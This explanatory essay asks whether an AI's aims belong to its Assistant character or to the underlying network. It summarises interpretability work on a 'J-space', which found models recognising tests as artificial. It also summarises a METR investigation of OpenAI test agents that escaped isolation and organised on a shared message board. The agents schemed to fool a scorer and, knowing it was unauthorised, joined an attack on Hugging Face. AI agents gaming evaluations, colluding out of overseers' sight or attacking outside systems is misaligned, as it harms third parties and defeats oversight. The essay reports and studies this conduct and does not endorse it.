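Even if a language model had stable preferences, it would be unclear what they belonged to. Before its assistant training, a model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, and the training makes one character, the Assistant, the usual one. In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the resulting aims belong to the Assistant or to the network that produces it. On one view they belong to the Assistant, and the network has no aims of its own. On another, the network could have aims that it pursues through whichever character it presents,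 so an Assistant's kindness would be weak evidence about those aims. Shard theory would allow a third possibility, a collection of context-dependent influences that don't add up to a single agent at either level.

These views predict different results when the model is trained to play a character other than the Assistant. If the aims belong to the Assistant, they should change. If they belong to the network, at least one should persist across very different characters, including those with no reason to hold it.

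### A workspace inside the network

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examine the internals of language models and report that the models have developed something with similar functions. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

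The Jacobian lens is a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It calculates how a small change in the activity of one layer would alter the model's output, both at that point in the text and later. It then averages the result over a thousand prompts, which separates a general readiness to mention a concept from that concept's role in a particular text. The lens can then list the words that the activity most favours at any moment in the model's processing. When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted, but the lens also picked up words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness".

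Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns that combine a few such concepts the J-space. A model can report its contents, bring a concept into it on request and use it to reason in several steps. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

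Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after assistant training and found that the J-space had acquired the Assistant's "point of view". Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a character other than Claude, the lens showed it marking its responses as fictional. This suggests that something persists beneath a temporary role. That could be the trained Assistant, so the finding doesn't show that the network has aims of its own. The researchers also found words suggesting that a model recognised a test as artificial. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour, which is a reason not to judge a model's aims only by its behaviour in tests.

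The J-space resembles a workspace, which makes information available to other processes. It shouldn't be treated as the model's controller, because a controller settles what those processes do. Someone might write both "feed the baby" and "charge the battery" on a whiteboard in the nursery, and everyone who reads it might act on it, but the board doesn't rank the two. Similarly, in the gating model of working memory, the stripes hold information while separate gates determine what enters them. Gurnee and colleagues observed some competition for entry to the J-space but don't know how closely it resembles the competition that the theory describes in the brain. They also don't claim to have found the theory's full architecture, since a language model has no obviously separate specialised processors and the broadcast happens within a single pass through the network. The lens is also incomplete,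 because its basic form detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

To show that the model has an internal controller, researchers would have to find a part that settles conflicts between aims over a range of tasks, and show that altering that part changes which aim the model pursues. In an experiment that comes closer to revising a model's aims, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. Standards can therefore influence behaviour through the J-space, although it remains unclear what ranks them when they conflict.

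### An aim that spread among agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used an improvised message board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they came to do it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The report bases its account of the agents' beliefs and motives largely on their written reasoning.

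OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The instructions ruled out other methods. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way, so many agents had tasks that were impossible. The aim of attacking Hugging Face developed in stages:

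1. One agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents, which were supposed to be isolated from it, were using the same store of software packages, and it found a way to leave a request for ideas there.
2. Other agents found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
3. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They began looking for a way to fool it.
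4. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the first and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and started assigning work to others.
5. Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. When one of them posted a way into the company's systems on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

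About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were worried about, so as METR understands it, they could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

The aim may not have spread only from one agent to another. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and many had the same kind of impossible task, so they could have arrived at the same idea independently. Similarly, two agents seem to have separately invented the private mailboxes that agents set up on the board, about five hours apart, before a third copied the idea. The wish to fool the scorer may also have arisen independently in many agents. There is clearer evidence that attacking Hugging Face spread through the board, because participation rose quickly after the post.

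The attack seems to have spread mainly because it looked useful for something the agents already wanted, not because they were ordered to join. METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven joined for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR did not check the classifications in detail, so these figures may be wrong.

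Agents sometimes put the group first. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to risk its own task on an experiment that might help the others. After the others urged it on, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Both agents weighed their own task against the group's interest and reached different conclusions, so the board had not imposed a single standard of evaluation.

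It also had no single top-level controller. The agent with the large budget issued roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, but other agents coordinated the attack. Agents settled some conflicts by posting "HOLD" or "VETO", though this worked inconsistently. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another refused to take part. METR found that such reservations very rarely limited what the agents did. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to act differently, these agents could classify an action as unauthorised and show no sign of wanting to refrain.

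The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but METR didn't investigate this. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

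It is also unclear how much the group depended on its coordinators. Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know, and the attack soon declined. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by then, but so had many of the agents they coordinated.
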